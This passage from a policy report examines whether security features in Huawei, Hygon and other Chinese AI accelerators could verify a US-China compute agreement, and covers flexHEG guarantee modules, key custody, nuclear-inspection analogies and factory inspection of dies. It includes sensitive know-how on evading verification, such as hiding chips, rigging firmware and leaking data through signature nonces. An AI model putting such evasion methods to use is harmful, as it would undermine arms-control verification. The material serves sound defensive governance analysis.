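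The identity key has a similar weakness. Dhar and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot pass off a simulated chip as a real one without the real chip's private key. That is a good argument when the attacker is a cloud company, but Huawei programs the key at the factory and could use a copy to answer in the chip's place. Huawei could also leave some chips off the list of public keys it gives to inspectors, and attestation would reveal nothing about those chips even if it worked perfectly for the declared ones.

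GuardAIn treats the server operator as untrusted and the chip manufacturer as trusted. In some data centres, one company fills both roles, as Huawei does at the Horinger campus.

Huawei could not easily give up its control over finished chips. According to the documentation for its Kunpeng server processors, the boot code checks the main public key against a fingerprint stored permanently in the chip's fuses. If Ascend works the same way, Huawei could authorise another party to sign firmware but could not remove its own ability to do so. Genuinely shared control would probably require changes before the fuses are set.

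Commercial protection also hides a chip's activity from inspectors. An inspector who logged in to a server would be shut out of the trusted execution environment, just as the server's administrator is. GuardAIn also disables the chip's performance-monitoring tools, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets, but inspectors could use the same tools to measure how much computing the chip has done. If Chinese companies widely adopted this kind of protection for commercial reasons, software-based monitoring could become harder.

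The existing features are more useful when Huawei and Beijing want a rule enforced. If China promised to keep Ascend chips out of Russia, for example, Huawei could use each chip's identity key for timed location checks, and secure boot would stop a reseller from installing firmware that avoided them. Beijing could use attestation to catch a private Chinese developer exceeding an agreed limit. In both cases the cheater would be a third party without Huawei's keys, which is much closer to the situation the hardware was designed for. The United States would still have to trust Beijing's account of the results.

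### What a governance use would still need

An agreement that relied on Ascend's own hardware would first need signed usage records, because attestation shows which software a chip is running but not how many operations it has performed. GuardAIn's modified task scheduler is a plausible place to measure this, since it already records every task that the host submits. New firmware might estimate the computation in each task and sign the running total. Each record would also need a serial number and a fingerprint of the previous record, so that an owner could not delete incriminating records unnoticed.

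The scheduler might even be able to distinguish training from ordinary use. To protect a training run, GuardAIn checks a combined plan with three parts: a forward pass that produces the model's answers, a backward pass that calculates how to improve its weights, and an update that changes them. Ordinary use has only the forward pass. A chip could in principle report that a plan included updates without revealing the data or the weights. Dhar and colleagues did not try this, and a developer with a reason to cheat would try to disguise the updates.

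Inspectors would also need attestation that works across thousands of linked chips. If all 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install gave valid replies to the inspectors' challenges, the inspectors still wouldn't know whether the chips were working on sixteen modest jobs or one enormous one. To show this, the chips would have to report which other chips they were exchanging data with. An ordinary server could check the signatures, since one challenge per chip per hour would produce about 44 replies a second.

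Huawei's plans come close to this. In its white paper, Huawei proposes that accelerators prove their identity and their software to a shared root of trust before they join a protected cluster, and that customers could then check the whole cluster with one attestation. Unisec would divide chips into trusted groups, each with its own master key, and admit only those that passed measurement. If the hardware also signed a list of each group's members, an inspector could see how large the groups were. Huawei intends the system to protect its customers, so it would have to add this list, but the change would be fairly small.

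Resistance to physical tampering is much harder to judge. A cloud company that tampered with its chips would risk its reputation and customers, but a state that wanted to evade an agreement could keep chips in its own laboratory for years. Huawei says its root of trust protects against chip tampering. But everything on its list of certified products is firmware or software, and neither the certification tests on the boot code nor GuardAIn covered side channels. An agreement would need specialists to attack finished Ascend chips with the equipment a state would have, and to try to recover the fused key. It would also need a plan for chips that failed these tests, since Huawei cannot fix a weakness in silicon or read-only memory with an update.

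Finally, people outside China would have to review the design. The Dutch certifications show that Huawei will accept some outside review. It paid a European laboratory to examine its boot code, and the evaluation of the first-stage code drew on audits of Huawei sites in Hangzhou, Suzhou and Dongguan. Reviewers acting for an agreement would also need to see the circuits of the security module, the code in read-only memory on the actual AI chip, and how Huawei creates keys and puts them into the fuses. They would need permission to share their findings with both governments. Huawei agreed to the Dutch evaluations on the understanding that the details would stay secret, and it may be far less willing to show the design of its most important chips to a government that has spent years trying to stop it from making them.

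## Security features in other Chinese accelerators

Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors and AI accelerators, publishes software that outsiders can use to check its chips remotely. For six other designers (Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren), it is unclear whether the chips have the keys and circuits that remote checking requires.

An agreement could not ignore Chinese designers other than Huawei. Epoch AI's estimates imply that they will make about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, twice the number needed for a 90-day run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

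| Chip | Root of trust | Secure boot | Attestation | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon accelerators (DCUs) | Yes, a key in each chip | Unclear | Yes | Yes, according to Hygon, without details |
| Hygon server processors | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| MetaX C500 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but it can work with one on a Huawei processor |
| Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and Biren | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

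"Unclear" does not mean absent. A firm can build a root of trust into a chip and describe it only to customers.

### Hygon's accelerators

Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0* is a software library that collects and checks attestation reports from the company's accelerators, called DCUs. The inspector supplies a 64-byte random value, and the library requests a report from each DCU in the server. In Hygon's format, a report contains the chip's identity number, the inspector's random value, a 32-byte measurement and a signature.

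The library first checks that the random value matches. It then verifies a chain of keys. Hygon's root key certifies a signing key, the signing key certifies the individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. If any link fails, Hygon's code rejects the report.

This is real attestation by the accelerator, but an attestation report reveals little about how the owner uses the chip. It has no field for the amount of computing done or for the other chips in the cluster. The code does not show which firmware the measurement covers or which DCU models can produce a report.

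The library would also be a poor way to count chips. It finds the DCUs by reading a list from the server's operating system, and it does not compare the count with the expected number. An owner who altered the operating system to hide seven of eight DCUs would still pass the check.

### Hygon's protected virtual machines

Hygon has published much more about its server processors. Their trusted execution environment, China Secure Virtualization (CSV), encrypts the memory of virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. A separate secure processor inside the chip manages the keys, so the cloud company cannot decrypt it.

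Jiang's *HYGON Secure Virtualization* describes three versions of the technology. The first encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, and the second also encrypts its processor registers. In the third, CSV3, the host gives the secure processor a region of memory, which the secure processor assigns to one virtual machine. Dedicated circuits then block anything else from reading or writing that memory. In *1st patchset for CSV3*, a Hygon engineer posting as wojiaohanliyang (2024) matches the three versions to the Hygon 2, 3 and 5 processors, respectively.

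CSV will look familiar to Western engineers. It follows the workflow of AMD's equivalent and reuses most of its Linux code, but with Chinese cryptographic algorithms in place of the Western ones, according to Hygon's patch note *Add Hygon SEV support* (2019) on the Linux kernel mailing list.

Hygon is still adding to CSV's attestation. In *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* (2024), the same engineer set out to let a CSV3 machine request its own report under a Linux version that lacked this function. In July 2025, wojiaohanliyang proposed that attestation also cover events recorded while the machine runs, which would help an inspector check what happened after start-up.

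Independent researchers have found a serious flaw in CSV's memory encryption. CSV encrypts memory in 16-byte pieces, mixing in a number, called a tweak, that should make identical data encrypt differently at different locations. In *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, Peng, Li and Zhang (2025) found that the tweak repeats within each 64-byte block, so identical pieces in a block produce identical encrypted text. They used these patterns to bypass a login check and to reconstruct a model's training data.

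The attacks expose or subvert work inside the virtual machine. They do not forge the chip's signature, so they are a bigger problem for an inspector's monitoring program running inside CSV than for a simple identity check. They come from the first comprehensive analysis of CSV's memory encryption, which came six years after Hygon submitted its Linux code. Less studied Chinese chips may well have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

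### The other six designers

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 designs for trusted execution environments on accelerators. The four industry designs came from Arm, AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The absence of Chinese firms from that group is weak evidence that their accelerators lack such environments, because the review leaves out Hygon's DCU.

Alibaba owns T-Head, but Alibaba Cloud's *Securely Deploy vLLM Inference Services in ACK Heterogeneous Confidential Computing Clusters*, updated in March 2026, describes a service that protects AI models with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Similarly, Baidu owns Kunlunxin, but its protected virtual machines use Intel's technology and GPUs with Nvidia's connections and software, according to BestHub's *How Baidu’s 7th‑Gen AI Confidential VM Achieves Full‑Stack Secure Compute*. T-Head and Kunlunxin chips may have lacked comparable protection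 when the companies designed these services, but customers' preference for Nvidia's software would explain the choice equally well.

The best evidence on MetaX comes from Huawei, whose *Inference Test with MX C500 Passthrough on cVM* gives instructions for running a language model on a MetaX C500 GPU attached to a protected virtual machine. The user installs the driver, loads the model and measures its speed, but never checks the GPU's identity. Either the C500 cannot prove its identity or the instructions leave out that step.

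### The Chinese standards

Chinese security hardware generally uses three national algorithms.

| Algorithm | Purpose | Western counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signatures, key exchange and public-key encryption | RSA, ECDSA, ECDH |
| SM3 | Fingerprints of data | SHA-256 |
| SM4 | Fast encryption of data with a shared key | AES |

When Hygon submitted its code, a Linux maintainer doubted that the unfamiliar algorithms were secure. Someone replied on the Linux kernel mailing list that SM2 is also an international ISO/IEC standard. Standardisation lets foreign cryptographers study the full specification, though it does not prove that the algorithm is secure.

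They can also check an SM2 signature without any Chinese secret. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The chip's public key *P* is a point on a curve, which the chip gets by multiplying a standard point *G* by its secret number. The inspector computes

*sG* + (*r* + *s*)*P*

and takes the horizontal coordinate *x* of the resulting point. The signature is valid if *r* equals *e* + *x*, apart from multiples of a fixed public number. Here *e* is an SM3 fingerprint of the message together with the signer's name and public key.

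The trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and records fingerprints of the software a computer starts. China also has its own version, the trusted cryptography module (TCM), which uses Chinese national cryptographic algorithms. Both modules are passive, so they can record that someone has replaced the operating system, but another component has to act on that record.

Trusted Computing 3.0, a framework from a Chinese industry alliance, adds active control. Huawei's paper *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes how this works on a server with its Kunpeng processor. The management controller receives power first and checks the start-up firmware before the main processor may run. After start-up, a program in the operating system continually reports what is running. If anything unauthorised is running, the controller can stop it, disable processor cores or restart the server.

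In principle, a government could use the same mechanism to enforce a rule on AI training by setting the controller's policy to block forbidden software. But whoever manages the server controls the policy, and a foreign inspector wouldn't know if the server silently blocked a program. The inspector would need a signed record of the policy and of each time the controller enforced it. Huawei's description also covers software on the main processor, not the firmware inside an attached accelerator.

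### What a foreign inspector would need

The software is easy by comparison. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* describes an open-source attestation service that already accepts evidence from Hygon's CSV, as well as from Intel, AMD and Arm systems.

The inspector would also need genuine public keys. Hygon's library comes with the company's root certificate and can download a certificate for each chip by its identity number. If the inspector relied on that download, Hygon could see which chips were under inspection and decide which ones to recognise. It would be safer to collect all the certificates before the chips were sold, and to keep a copy outside China.

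The inspector also has to know which firmware each fingerprint identifies. Huawei's *Remote Attestation* calls the approved fingerprint a "baseline value". If the manufacturer supplies that value without the code, the inspector is approving firmware that nobody outside the company has read. Each new version would need another review.

### Using the host processor instead

For accelerators with no protection of their own, Huawei offers Confidential Device Assignment (CoDA), a method that relies on the server's Kunpeng processor.

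CoDA first needs a protected virtual machine. Arm, the British company whose architecture Kunpeng uses, designed hardware for this, but Huawei says existing Arm servers lacked full support for it. Huawei therefore developed virtCCA, which provides the main functions of Arm's design using TrustZone, an older Arm technology. A small monitoring program manages the protected machines and blocks the host's operating system from accessing them. According to Huawei's *Measurement Startup*, Kunpeng's security module records a fingerprint of the protective firmware, and the system adds a report on the virtual machine's start-up.

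CoDA then attaches an accelerator to that virtual machine. According to the Kunpeng documentation, a controller sits where the processor meets the PCIe bus, the standard connection for add-in cards. This controller and the unit that controls which memory each card can reach let the protected virtual machine use the accelerator and block the host's software from doing so. The accelerator needs no new circuits. Huawei has tested the method with Nvidia's A100 and L20 and with the C500, and the Kunpeng release notes also list Huawei's own 310P.

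For governance, inspectors could approve a program that logs every job sent to an accelerator. The program could run in the protected virtual machine with sole use of the card, and the processor's attestation would show that the approved program had started. This would work even with an old accelerator that has no secret key.

But the signature comes from the processor, which cannot verify the card's identity. According to Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough*, a guide to an earlier release, the function "does not support device authentication". A card could give a false model name, or run altered firmware that misreports its work. Attestation by the accelerator itself at least ties the report to a key inside the chip.

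Accelerators in large clusters often exchange data over direct links that bypass the host processor, so a log on the host might not capture their joint work. An owner could also move a card to an undeclared server, and location checks would still show the original processor in the right place. CoDA does not require the card to decrypt anything, so data has to reach it unencrypted, and someone with physical access could read or change that data.

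Using Kunpeng to check a MetaX chip also means trusting Huawei, which controls the processor's root of trust. The newest hardware may not help yet. Although the Kunpeng 950 supports Arm's own design, its list of devices for protected attachment includes network cards, drives and cryptographic hardware but no AI accelerators.

### A common minimum

It would be easier to standardise what the chips report than their security architecture. Wang and colleagues found that 43 of the 51 designs supported only one type of accelerator, and that most lacked something essential for correct attestation. Forcing eight Chinese designers to adopt one security architecture could take years, while a common report could work across different hardware.

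Every chip would need at least a registered key, a signed report of its identity and firmware, and outside review of its design, just as an inspector would want from an Ascend. The review would have to cover every model, because a developer trying to evade the agreement would choose the one with the weakest protection.

Hygon's report format reserves 128 bytes for future use. A running total of operations and a serial number would take 8 bytes each, and a fingerprint of the previous report would take 32 bytes, leaving 80 for a fingerprint of the list of connected chips. Hygon would still have to write firmware that measured these things accurately.

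The Chinese industry standard T/GCC 1005—2025 sets requirements and tests for confidential computing platforms, and the national framework it cites includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing. Negotiators could add a governance report to such a standard instead of asking each firm for a special feature.

A second signing key could reduce the need to trust every manufacturer. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a system already in use on Hygon processors that adds a TPM certified by an independent authority. The inspector checks reports from both the TPM and the processor, so a forger would need both keys. *CCxTrust* (2024) proposes a similar combination. However, the TPM could not check what happens inside the accelerator. If the accelerator's firmware reported a false total, the TPM's signature would only confirm that the server had passed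 it on.

The minimum requirement for chips already in use depends on the security features their designers built in. A firm could update the firmware of chips that have a suitable key, but it cannot add a secret key to finished chips that have nowhere secure to store one. Inspectors would have to count those chips in person and use host attestation as supporting evidence.

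## Governance features that both states could trust

A governance feature on an AI chip has to satisfy two governments. The host state, where the chip runs, needs to know that the feature cannot leak secrets or disable the chip. The inspecting state needs to know that the feature's reports are true. Under a reciprocal agreement, the United States and China would each be both host and inspector, so China could demand the same powers over Nvidia's chips that the United States wanted over Huawei's.

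Either side's supplier could rig the feature. Huawei could make it under-report, and an American supplier could hide a leak or an off-switch in a part meant for Chinese data centres.

Even a tiny leak through a chip's signed reports could matter. Each signature made with SM2, the Chinese signature standard, depends on a fresh 32-byte random number, which anyone with a copy of the signing key can recover. A rigged chip could replace that number with scrambled stolen data, and the signature would still be valid. If all 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's planned cluster did this in one report an hour, they would leak about 5 megabytes an hour. Leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model at that rate would take more than 20 years, but a 32-byte key that decrypts the weights would fit in a single report. Some signature methods, including a common form of RSA, allow only one valid signature per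 message and so leave no room for hidden data.

### Dividing the design and the keys

| Arrangement | What the states build | Who holds the keys | What each side reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National features to a shared standard | Reporting features in each country's own chips | Each chip's designer | Report formats and lists of public keys | The designer makes chips that misreport |
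| Firmware with two signatures | Chips that run only firmware both states have signed | Each state holds one signing key; the designer still installs identity keys | Firmware source code | Hidden circuits get around the firmware, or one state withholds its signature |
| Joint security module | A small separate processor in a sealed case, fitted to any accelerator | Both states sign updates; the module creates its own identity key under joint supervision | The module's full design and how the accelerator connects to it | The accelerator feeds the module false data, or someone opens the case |
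| Open root of trust | A published security circuit inside each chip | Whoever programs the chip's fuses | Everything about that circuit, little about the rest of the chip | The factory makes something other than the published design |

A shared standard requires the least of both governments, but American inspectors would still rely on Huawei's keys and Chinese inspectors on Nvidia's. This arrangement may be enough for enforcing a rule on private companies or foreign buyers, but not between governments that suspect each other.

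Requiring both states to sign firmware would stop Huawei from quietly changing it. This would probably work only on new chips with both states' public keys in their fuses, since Huawei may be unable to give up its power to sign firmware for existing chips. Each government would then depend on the other for firmware fixes. If Nvidia found a serious flaw, it could not fix the chips in American data centres until Beijing signed the new firmware.

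Two open designs exist for the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block of circuitry that designers can put inside a larger data-centre chip, and it does the same basic jobs as the root of trust that Huawei describes. Huawei could build either design, and Chinese engineers could check every line of it beforehand.

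A published design can still contain a backdoor. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, was a public American standard when cryptographers began to suspect that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite this case and suggest that engineers from both sides justify each design choice to each other, or start again with a joint design. A simple additional precaution for random numbers is for each state to supply its own number and the module to combine the two, so that neither state can predict the result unless it learns the other's number.

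Mathematical proof can help secure the software. Davidad's *flexHEG* cites a Pentagon research programme that showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. No comparable method can prove that a sealed case will resist a drill or a laser.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed plan for a joint module is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack. The design has four main parts.

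The *secure processor*, which later papers call the guarantee processor, is a small open-source computer beside the accelerator. It has its own clock and secret key, checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules, and signs a short statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations". The details of the model never leave the device. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest giving the secure processor about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it can repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers.

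The *interlock* puts the secure processor on the only path by which data enters or leaves the accelerator. The inspector then needs to know very little about the accelerator, which is especially useful when the chip is a proprietary Chinese design. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, making it possible to tell which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

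Counting the operations in a large training run requires a way to avoid counting the same ones twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each module kept only a running total, A's module would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the chips had done only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each module keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and sends the whole list with the data, so A's module can count its own 2,000 only once. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes.

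A developer could still try to reset the count by removing a half-trained model and bringing it back as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne propose holding unexplained data for a fixed period before letting it in. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs and nine waits to reach 10^27, which would take more than two years.

The *secure enclosure* surrounds the accelerator and the secure processor. In one version, a mesh of fine wires runs through the walls, and sensors detect any change in its electrical properties. If someone tampers with it, a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark for inspectors to find, and a tamper-responsive one also wipes the keys or destroys the chip. Commercial enclosures with the highest American security rating exist, but they protect small cryptographic processors. An enclosure for a Blackwell chip would have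 to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though nobody outside government knows the cost per device. How much this matters depends on what the state wants. China would have to open the enclosures of about 63,000 average Ascend chips without leaving marks to carry out a secret 90-day run of 10^26 operations, whereas a thief might need to open only one to steal a finished model.

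The last part is the *update process*, in which the secure processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. The rules can also expire, for instance after three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version.

### Fitting it to real chips

Petrie and Aarne's preferred shortcut is to replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already puts its own network cards in Nvidia's racks, so an outside supplier can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator.

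The shortcut looks much weaker for Huawei. A network card handles only the traffic that leaves a group of directly linked chips, and Huawei's next system is meant to link 8,192 chips in one group. If those were Ascend 950s, they would equal about 4,100 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days without any traffic between the chips passing through the card. The card might also read the accelerators' memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner could falsify those readings. Huawei would probably have to change its own hardware to put the interlock on the links between chips.

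So far, researchers have built and tested parts of the design. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report describes work on a demonstration unit costing under $5,000, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, researchers presented tests in which they destroyed GPUs with blasting caps, looking for the smallest charge that worked reliably.

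Nvidia's commercial Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections among its 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat. But a foreign government would struggle to check how the encryption works, because Nvidia leaves many technical details of its GPU protection unpublished (Gu, 2026).

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could deploy a version in two to four years if it was easy to integrate. If designers had to build it into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. That estimate is based on Nvidia's pace of replacement, and Huawei's customers may keep old chips longer because they are short of them.

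Some researchers would rather not depend on a trusted part in every accelerator. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system, designed for rival states, that engineers could add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would put a jointly trusted device on the data centre's outside connection.

### Who can change the rules

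Requiring both states to sign new rules prevents either from changing the rules alone, but every chip would lock if the old rules expired before the two governments agreed on replacements. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider letting some of the signatories extend the old rules.

If the United States and China are the only signatories, extending the rules on a chip works poorly whether it takes one signature or both. If one is enough, China could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones in some of its own data centres. If both are needed, either government can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. A third signatory would allow decisions by two out of three, but any two could then combine against the third. Each government would be unlikely to accept an ally of the other as the third signatory.

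Chips could report which version they are running, which would expose a secret extension on any chip that responded. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them elsewhere under the old rules.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting two secure processors in each device, one from each bloc, and comparing their outputs. A backdoor in one would then show up as a mismatch. But if a mismatch locks the accelerator, either state could disable it by making its own processor output a wrong result. It would be safer if a mismatch blocked only the signed report and left the accelerator running while inspectors investigate.

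The identity keys need joint custody too. Each module could generate its secret key internally and release only the matching public key. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of public keys. Neither state could then add or remove a module without creating a mismatch between the lists.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem in trying to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, because the measurements that would prove it can also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers responded with the information barrier, a device that takes the measurements inside a closed system and displays only a yes or no.

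From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check nuclear weapons material without revealing secret data, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov later finished a prototype with help from American laboratories. It measured neutrons and gamma rays, then used lights to show whether an object contained more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Britain and Norway began designing a gamma-ray device together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors see the underlying data.

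The information barrier carries over well to AI chips. A secure processor that reports only whether a run stayed below 10^26 operations does the same job. A method for checking the equipment also carries over well. The host supplies several identical devices, and the inspector picks some at random to use and others to take apart. The host can keep the used devices afterwards, in case they have recorded something secret.

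In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only a few thousand transistors. People can examine a chip that simple, and nobody in the 1970s had a reason to sabotage it for a future warhead inspection. A flexHEG processor is harder to keep simple because it has to encrypt hundreds of gigabytes a second and accept new software for years. It would help to keep the part that holds the keys and signs the reports very small, and to treat the fast encryption hardware as less trustworthy.

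A warhead inspection also checks a physical property that doesn't change, while AI developers can reorganise a training run to get around the definition in the rules. Progress in nuclear verification has also been discouragingly slow. The Sarov device was demonstrated in 2009, thirteen years after the Trilateral Initiative began, and no treaty has used it. Simpler equipment did better under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when American inspectors used neutron counters to check that Soviet missile canisters did not contain a banned type with three warheads.

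### Reporting without disabling

That nuclear equipment gave information to the inspecting state but could not disable a warhead. Governments decided how to respond. A chip agreement could work the same way. The original flexHEG idea was a chip that enforced agreed rules by itself and never had to report to anyone. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, concluded that early versions probably could not do this, partly because a chip cannot detect what its owner intends to do with the results. They now treat reporting alone as a serious alternative.

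A device that only reports would differ from the full design in three ways. Its rules would never expire, because each report would include the version the chip was running. Tampering would wipe the signing key but leave the accelerator working, so after a false alarm the host would lose the key and undergo an inspection but keep a working chip. And the secure processor would receive a copy of the accelerator's data without being able to block the original.

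The last change would make the evidence less trustworthy, because a processor that receives only a copy of the data is easier to deceive than an interlock that all the data must pass through. But an interlock can also stop the data. One compromise would be to keep the interlock but give the host a physical bypass behind a tamper-evident seal. China could then restart its chips if the American-approved part failed, but inspectors would find the broken seal.

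Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting alone may also make an agreement more stable. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race is worth *U*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it does not, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *w*. Losing counts as zero, so breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

*U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1

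If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below 74%. With reporting alone, a state that notices cheating can start racing immediately, which keeps *w* closer to 50%. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly found a way around them could race while its rival's chips stayed locked.

The model assumes two evenly matched states, but the United States and China are not evenly matched in computing power. If Washington expected to win 80% of the time, it would prefer the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie note that the weaker state could offer concessions to make up the difference. They also accept that an agreement without enforcement could collapse suddenly, because every chip would be ready for prohibited work as soon as a government decided to leave.

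The two governments could therefore agree on reporting without agreeing on remote disabling, and this is probably the only version with a chance in the near term. Even reporting would be difficult for China to accept, because its complaint about Nvidia's H20 covered tracking as well as remote shutdown. Beijing would be more likely to accept a report that stated only whether an agreed limit had been exceeded, in a format that Chinese engineers could read before it left the building. Washington would have to accept the same for American data centres.

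The main drawback of a device that only reports is that it could not disable missing chips. If China said that 10,000 Ascend chips had disappeared, an expiring licence would eventually stop them wherever they were. With a report-only device, the reports would stop and inspectors would have to find the chips.

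## Checking at the factory that chips carry the agreed features

Inspectors could check AI chips against an agreed design by taking apart a random sample and examining it under a microscope. Researchers have shown that this works on small, older chips, but published methods are far too slow for a whole Ascend die. A microscope also can't show whether the factory kept a copy of a chip's secret key, so inspectors would have to watch some of the production as well.

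### From design file to finished chip

Engineers first describe a chip in a language much like computer code. Software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which gives the position of every shape on every layer. From the layout, the fab makes masks, the patterned plates that the lithography machine uses to print each layer on the wafer.

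| Stage | What an inspector could check | What the maker would reveal | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | The agreed features are present and connected | The security circuits, and probably much of the accelerator | A different design sent to the fab |
| Masks | The patterns match the approved layout | The full layout and the fab's printing tricks | A second set of masks |
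| Wafers in process | Wafers follow the declared steps | Machines, recipes and output | Changes made between visits |
| Finished dies | Sampled dies match the layout | Transistor dimensions and the full layout | Dies that nobody offers for sampling |
| Writing of keys | Each chip has a registered key and locked settings | The number of chips and their identities | A secret copy of the key |
| Packaging | The right dies and security module are in the package | Memory suppliers and assembly yield | Changes inside the dies |
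| Final test | The chip answers a challenge and runs at its declared speed | Performance and failure rates | Behaviour that a hidden trigger starts later |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that inspectors who distrust the designer as well as the fab must confirm that the silicon matches the layout, that the layout matches the netlist, and that the netlist contains no backdoor. They could rerun the design software instead of working backwards from the layout, but it may give a different result each time, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Inspectors also need to see more than the security module, because Huawei could include a genuine module as a decoy and leave it disconnected from the parts that matter.

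Approving a good design doesn't prevent later tampering. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against malicious changes. Three attackers found weaknesses in even the best layouts.

A change to the masks would be hard to keep secret inside an ordinary company. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that such a change normally needs several sign-offs, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many employees. These controls protect well against a rogue engineer but less well against a government that orders the change, although every extra person involved could still become a whistleblower. Inspectors could also record a fingerprint of the approved mask data and seal the masks between production runs. They would have more masks to check at SMIC than at TSMC, because SMIC prints its finest patterns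 in several passes.

At the packaging stage, inspectors would mainly want to see how the parts connect. Commercial X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That is too coarse to show transistors but fine enough to show the solder joints between a die and its package.

The final test should include a speed check, because a designer could hide computing power by understating what a chip can do. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or working out the operations per clock cycle from images of the circuits and measuring the clock speed separately.

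### Taking a die apart

*From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from hardware. To examine a chip, a laboratory usually removes the package with acid or a milling machine. It may cut one die in half to learn the thickness and material of each layer. It then strips another die layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam, and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins thousands of overlapping images, lines up the layers and identifies the wires and transistors.

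An inspector who already has the approved layout can skip much of the reconstruction and look for differences between the layout and the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four chips from successive generations of manufacturing. A chip's logic consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers choose from a library, with filler cells in the gaps. The red team simulated ten changes per chip by replacing logic cells in the design files with filler or with different logic cells, so that a genuine chip appeared to contain extra or substituted cells.

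The blue team did not know how many changes had been made or where they were. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software cut out the image of every cell and compared it with a reference image of the same cell type. To find added cells, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack.

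| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The software took only two to five hours per chip. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms. The three misses were all on the newest chip, so it was unclear whether the images or the cells themselves caused them.

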